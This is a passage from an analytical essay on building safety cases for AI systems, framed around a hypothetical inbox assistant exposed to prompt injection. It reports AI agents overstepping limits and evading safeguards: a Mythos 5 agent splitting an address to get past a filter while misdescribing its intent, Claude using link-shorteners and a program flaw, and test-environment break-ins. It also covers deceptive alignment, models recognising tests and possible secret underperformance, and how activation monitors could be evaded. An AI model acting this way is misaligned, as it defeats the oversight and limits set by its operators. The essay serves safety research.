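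A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, so the researchers needed to know how the model worked to write one. If the model attends more to larger numbers, for example, they can calculate the smallest possible difference in attention and prove that smaller numbers can't change the answer by much. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less accuracy, but a better understanding of the model gave a stronger guarantee for the same length.

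The main obstacle was a large number of small errors with no obvious pattern. They mostly cancel out when the model runs, but a proof that can't describe them has to allow for the case where they all push in the same harmful direction, which can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. These models had only one layer and no MLP blocks, and the problem is likely to get worse with depth because each layer adds its own errors.

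Low-probability estimation doesn't provide the certainty of a proof. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also in 2024, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare token on random inputs from a known source. The true rates were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model. If the token never appeared in 65,000 ordinary test runs, that would show only that its rate was below about 1 in 22,000, so ordinary testing couldn't tell these rates apart.

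The more successful approach, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million, and a tester finds a way to choose inputs so that it occurs on one in a hundred. If the failing inputs are now 10,000 times as common as they should be, the tester counts each failure as one ten-thousandth of a failure and estimates the true rate from a few thousand runs. If the search misses a whole type of failing input, the estimate will be too low, with no sign of a problem.

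The second approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internals more directly. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output, so it can give an estimate without finding any failures. In these tests it was less accurate than importance sampling, though both did better than ordinary testing.

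The largest of these models had four layers, and the rare event was a single token. Sending a customer's records to a stranger is harder to define, because the inbox assistant could do it in many ways and over several steps. The estimate also applies only to inputs from the chosen source, so, like ordinary testing, it may not hold against an attacker who writes a new kind of email.

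## Safety cases built on each way of counting

The company still has to decide whether the inbox assistant may answer real mail. It would help to have an estimate of how often the model fails, a list of the tools the assistant controls, and a check on the model's stored weights. A safety case combines such evidence in one argument, but its author has to choose which units the argument is about. The published frameworks mostly start with the whole deployment and divide it only as far as necessary.

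### From the whole deployment down to its parts

Clymer and colleagues based their 2024 framework on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a machine can fail and what the consequences would be. They call the whole deployment, including people as well as software, a macrosystem. In their example, OpenAI's macrosystem contains millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing the deployment.

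The developer describes the macrosystem and its setting, then replaces the broad claim that it won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out. For the inbox assistant, one such outcome is a stranger receiving customer records. The developer then justifies some assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't access the model's weights. Next, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems. The case has to show that the subsystems are unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes, either alone or together.

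Their example of a subsystem is an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. The inbox assistant's company could likewise treat its filter and main model as one subsystem, since the two share a base model.

The developer can attach a probability to each claim and combine them into an overall estimate. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the period the case covers. By the 3/n bound, a developer who relied on experience alone would need about 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe. The estimate therefore has to come from the smaller claims, so a bad division into subsystems can make it as inaccurate as a bad measurement can.

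The framework also rates 16 arguments that a developer could make about a subsystem. One of the highest-rated relies on models reasoning in text that people can read. That rating is less justified now. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that monitoring such text became drastically harder with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can also control what it writes in its reasoning.

### The model's place in the argument

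*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the argument by subject into four parts. (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.) One part deals with ethics, which for the inbox assistant would mean weighing saved staff time against customers' privacy. Another covers the whole system, including its tools and human approvals. A third covers models built for a single purpose, such as the filter, and a fourth covers general-purpose models, such as the main model. A flaw in the shared base model would weaken both the third and fourth parts.

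Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't do harm on its own. A model's knowledge of biology can lead to a weapon only if someone has bad intentions and the necessary materials. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends partly on the model's surroundings, which a safety case that examined only the model would leave out.

Aviation regulators take a similar view. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, never software by itself. They also report that no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. Crashes involving software happened because the requirements missed a hazard, as with the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

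This is a reason to spend a lot of time specifying what the inbox assistant must never do. It does less to justify neglecting the model, because aviation engineers can check that their software does what they specified. Bloomfield and Rushby say such checking depends on understanding how the software works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour.

### Objections from safety engineers

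Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Feakins et al. contrast this with aerospace, where a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step among many.

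Clymer and colleagues recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this track record no longer supports the recommendation if AI developers borrow the name but none of the methods. They also object to a proposal to write a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

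Their worked case uses two hazardous events to show how a risk assessment would inform the safety argument. The first is a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity not to. Their approach covers choices made during development, such as changing the training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or considering beforehand whether a new architecture would make a model's reasoning harder to follow.

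Neither hazard is a component, so an analyst who began with a parts list might not think of either. For the inbox assistant, an analyst who began the safety case at deployment would take the shared base model as given, while one who began at the design stage would ask why the engineers chose it. The approach is harder for a company that buys a finished model and has no say in its training, because it would have to depend on whatever the supplier is willing to disclose.

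### Assertions that combine automatically

A long document also goes out of date quickly when engineers update a system every week. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes replacing it with small machine-readable records that a program combines as developers assemble the system. Each record has six fields:

(property, description, metric, value, evidence, context).

In one example, the property is robustness to attack, the metric is an image classifier's accuracy under a standard attack, and the value is 0.85. The evidence field contains the hash of the model file, which ties the claim to that exact model.

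Rules then determine what happens to a claim when something changes. A record might state that a dataset contains no personal information. Once developers train a model on the data, the program replaces that yes-or-no claim with a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorised. A broad claim can also depend on narrower ones. For example, a system counts as truthful only if its source data and its document search both pass their checks. Zhao's prototype, used on a system that retrieves documents for a language model, blocked versions that broke a preset policy. This shows that the gate works as programmed, but not that the scores predict harm.

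For parallel parts, such as two models with robustness of 0.8 and 0.6 that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests that a conservative choice is to give the pair the lower score, 0.6. This is a safe estimate if an attacker has to defeat both models, because the attack then succeeds at most 20% of the time. But if defeating either one is enough, and the two fail on different inputs, attacks could succeed 60% of the time and the true score would be 0.4. The inbox assistant has both arrangements, since a malicious email has to get past the filter and the model, but either the mail tool or the database tool could do damage alone.

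Rewording a warning label outside the model, as Han did, can make an attack far more successful without changing the model's hash. The old robustness claim would then stay in force unless the context field recorded the label.

Zhao also mentions "the absence of deceptive circuits" as a property that a record could hold. No current method could justify a simple "true" in that field, because researchers can't list all of a large model's circuits, and a search that finds no deceptive ones may have missed some. It would be more honest to record which layers the developers searched, what method they used, and how many planted circuits that method had found in trials.

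### What the companies' risk reports argue about

Some AI companies now publish documents that resemble safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives a similar rating and excludes threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role. A stranger's email attack on the inbox assistant would fall outside that later report's scope.

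Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed example. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The claims sort possible misbehaviour by whether anyone has observed it and whether it would appear everywhere or only in certain contexts. This is closer to the count of ways of failing that Scholl had in mind in 2024 than to a list of parts. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others would be much weaker without it, because finding no misbehaviour is weak evidence if a model can hide what it does.

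Earlier documents relied more on comparison between models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, cited experience with previous models as part of its evidence. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic gave this experience less weight than before because the new model was so much more capable. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low risk, and had no new worrying properties.

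Any mistake in the earlier rating carries over into an argument by comparison. Three weeks after the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

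The unit can also be larger than a model. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes a pilot study in which the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed AI agents inside four companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, with each company as the unit.

| Document | Unit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | earlier models, monitoring of training, tests of hidden reasoning and secret-keeping |
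| Anthropic, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | evaluations and comparison with Fable 5 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, mainly in internal use | earlier models, deliberately misaligned training runs, alignment tests, monitoring |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | alignment tests, simulated coding tasks, attacks by automated testers |

OpenAI ran more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result compares two models and doesn't give a failure rate for any particular deployment. OpenAI also warns that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what its alignment results show.

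These arguments seem to rely little on knowledge of the models' internals. No claim or sub-claim title in Anthropic's August report mentions features or circuits. Interpretability has a clearer role in investigating particular behaviour. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on internal analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations on records from training.

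The August report has a good example of what this can add, described in IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers asked a Mythos 5 agent to get data from a web page but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent split the address into pieces to get past it. In its written reasoning, the agent called this a harmless connection test, but a method for decoding the model's internal activity indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. The split address was suspicious by itself, so the decoding mainly provided evidence of intent.

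Outside reviewers have had limited access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much more access for that review and for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that it found most informative, so readers can follow the argument but can't check much of its support.

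### An argument from limited permissions

The inbox assistant's company could treat the model as an opaque component and assume that it will obey anyone whose text it reads. The top claim would then be that, with the tools it has, no outside message or document can make the assistant disclose one customer's record to somebody else.

A tool that searches outgoing mail for customer records might not be enough, because the model could paraphrase a record or spread it over several replies. Limiting what the model can read would be safer. While the assistant handles an email, the database would return only the record of the customer whose verified address sent it, and the document search would leave out files about other customers. Each email would also get a fresh session, so that no information about other customers carries over. A poisoned document could still contain an instruction to forward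 the current customer's record to an attacker, so the mail tool would send replies only to the original sender.

The evidence would be the code for these rules, the results of attempts to break them, and the settings of the running system. If the company has 50,000 customers, one successful email could expose any of their records under the original design. With the new rules, an attacker who took over a customer's mailbox could get only that customer's record.

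The assumption most likely to fail is that the running system has the same limits as the design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in, in addition to the three disclosed in July, again from a test environment that was mistakenly online. The break-in happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August. They then scanned roughly 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious.

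The company should therefore put the limits in the tools' code instead of in the model's instructions. It should also run a program that regularly attempts forbidden requests, such as asking for a second customer's record, and shuts the assistant down if one succeeds.

### An argument from intact weights

The top claim of a case built on parameters would instead be that the model answering the mail has exactly the same parameters as the one the company tested. A hash can support this for all 70 billion parameters, even if nobody knows what any of them does. The company would add access logs and occasional checks of the weights in memory as further evidence.

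Some security measures at AI companies protect weights from theft. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model) among the restrictions OpenAI introduced for GPT-6 Astra. Encryption stops a thief from using a stolen copy, while a hash reveals changes to the original. The inbox assistant's company should care about theft as well, because an attacker with a copy of the base model could practise on it.

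At best, this argument shows that the old test results still apply to the current weights. It is most likely to fail in its assumption that the tested model was safe, because a malicious email can manipulate a model without changing any of its parameters. Clymer and colleagues also treat the security of weights as a supporting assumption, which the developer justifies before discussing how the AI behaves.

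It does recommend sealing everything the company tested into one package, which is a useful design change. The hash would cover the system prompt, the label on outside mail and the tool settings as well as the weights. Any mismatch would stop the assistant until it had passed its tests again. A company that rents its model can't hash the weights, so it would need a provider that offers fixed versions and announces every change.

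### An argument from features and circuits

Ideally, a case based on the model's internals would show that no circuit leads from an instruction in outside text to the mail tool. Nobody can show this today because lists of features are too unreliable and incomplete. The company could test the more modest claim that when the model is about to follow an outsider's instruction, a monitor reading its activations will detect this and hold the reply for a person to check.

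Engineers would record the model's activations when it obeyed malicious text and when it read similar text without obeying. They would choose the features or neurons that best separated the two cases, then test the monitor on new kinds of attack. They should also suppress those features or neurons and see whether the model obeys less often. If it doesn't, the monitor may only be detecting the style of the test emails. Even if the monitor caught every attack in testing, that would be evidence of a low miss rate only for the kinds of attack tested.

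False alarms would limit how sensitive the monitor could be. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 emails a day, and ten of them take control of the model. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would hold about 109 replies a day, and staff would have to find the nine bad ones. Staff could manage that number, but people who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

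The monitor's weak point is the assumption that every attack uses the features it watches. An attack could work through other features, or the overlap between features could hide the signal. The recommended design uses a model whose activations the company can read, which rules out many rented models. The monitor is placed where it can stop a message before the mail tool sends it. The company would have to rebuild and retest the monitor whenever it changed the model.

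### How far limited permissions can go

Many security specialists would accept the argument from permissions, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model and its evidence is about ordinary code. A company can also argue that a model is too weak to do harm whatever its permissions. To support that argument, Clymer and colleagues want a team of testers to work out how a model could cause the harm and set tasks that require the same skills. The developer then trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. A small model might pass as too weak to break into the company's network, but GPT-6 Astra would not. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI says that the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

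The best reply is that permissions are software too, and a capable model can get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic flaw in a program to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but they occurred without an outside attacker.

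Correctly applied settings can also allow too much access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on real systems. The article attributes the summer's incidents both to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This account places more blame on the models than Anthropic's earlier one, which described the July incidents as mainly a harness and operational failure.

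As the trick with shortened links shows, a rule that inspects the address a model asks for can fail if the address leads somewhere else. It may be better to keep the model from supplying an address at all. In the inbox assistant's revised design, the mail tool does this by taking the recipient from the incoming message. A model would have to find a flaw in the tool itself to get around that limit, which becomes more plausible as models get better at hacking. The limit would also stop the assistant from forwarding a complaint to a supplier, so somebody in the company would probably ask for an exception eventually.

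### Rare and concealed failures

Some researchers think behavioural evidence will never be enough, because the failures that matter most are either too rare to show up in tests or deliberately hidden. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to turn up in use. Hidden failures are even harder to detect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised its tests. According to Transformer, Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model if the model secretly tried to underperform.

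In principle, a developer could overcome both problems by showing that the model internally represents whether its actions are safe, and that it represents them as harmless. This might cover untested inputs. Clymer and colleagues include such an argument in their framework, but say it will probably require fundamental research advances.

Developers can also address rare failures without knowledge of a model's internals. Bloomfield and Rushby would have another component compensate for the weak one, as a nuclear plant's shutdown system does. A tool that can reply only to the sender applies the same limit to every email, however rare, whether the model is confused or deceptive. Internal monitors also have a sampling problem, because engineers can check them only against failures they know how to produce.

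This answer works for harmful actions but not for a lack of effort, because permissions can't make a model try. If the inbox assistant quietly gave poor answers to complaints about one product, no rule in the mail tool would reveal it. The company could have employees answer a random sample of the same emails and compare the results. The sample would come from real mail, so the model would have no test to recognise. This check is weaker where people can't easily judge the quality of the work, as in much scientific research, and evidence from inside the model would be worth more there.

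### Safety cases and adaptive attackers

A safety case describes a system at one point in time, whereas attackers keep looking for whatever it leaves out. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and cite work that found significant differences between them. Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for harm that a system does to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings do to the system. A prompt injection involves both, because a stranger subverts the assistant and the assistant then harms a customer. A safety case that considered only accidental faults would miss the subversion.

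Greenblatt also objects, in a point Feakins and colleagues discuss, that writing safety cases harms how researchers think, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. This has happened in other industries. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork.

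Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case should collect evidence of risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to how AI developers have used the method. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that a company rushing to release a product would follow it. Clymer and colleagues suggest having independent experts write a "risk case" arguing the opposite side, so that the decision-maker hears both. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But those were meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using the two together.

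The nuclear industry has a more direct answer to the problem of attackers. Its engineers define a design basis, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the worst conditions a plant has to withstand. The financial sector does the same for threats. The inbox assistant's safety case could name the strongest attacker it covers, such as an outsider with one week, 100 emails and no copy of the base model. Testers could then try to disprove the claim. If someone leaked the base model, the claim would lapse, and an auditor could withdraw approval until the company had tested the assistant against the stronger attacker.

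Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even in settings without attackers. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because studies have shown they work. For the inbox assistant, the objection about attackers matters most for the activation monitor, since someone with a copy of the model could practise against a similar monitor until an email got through. It matters less for the rule about replies, because rewording an email doesn't change who sent it.
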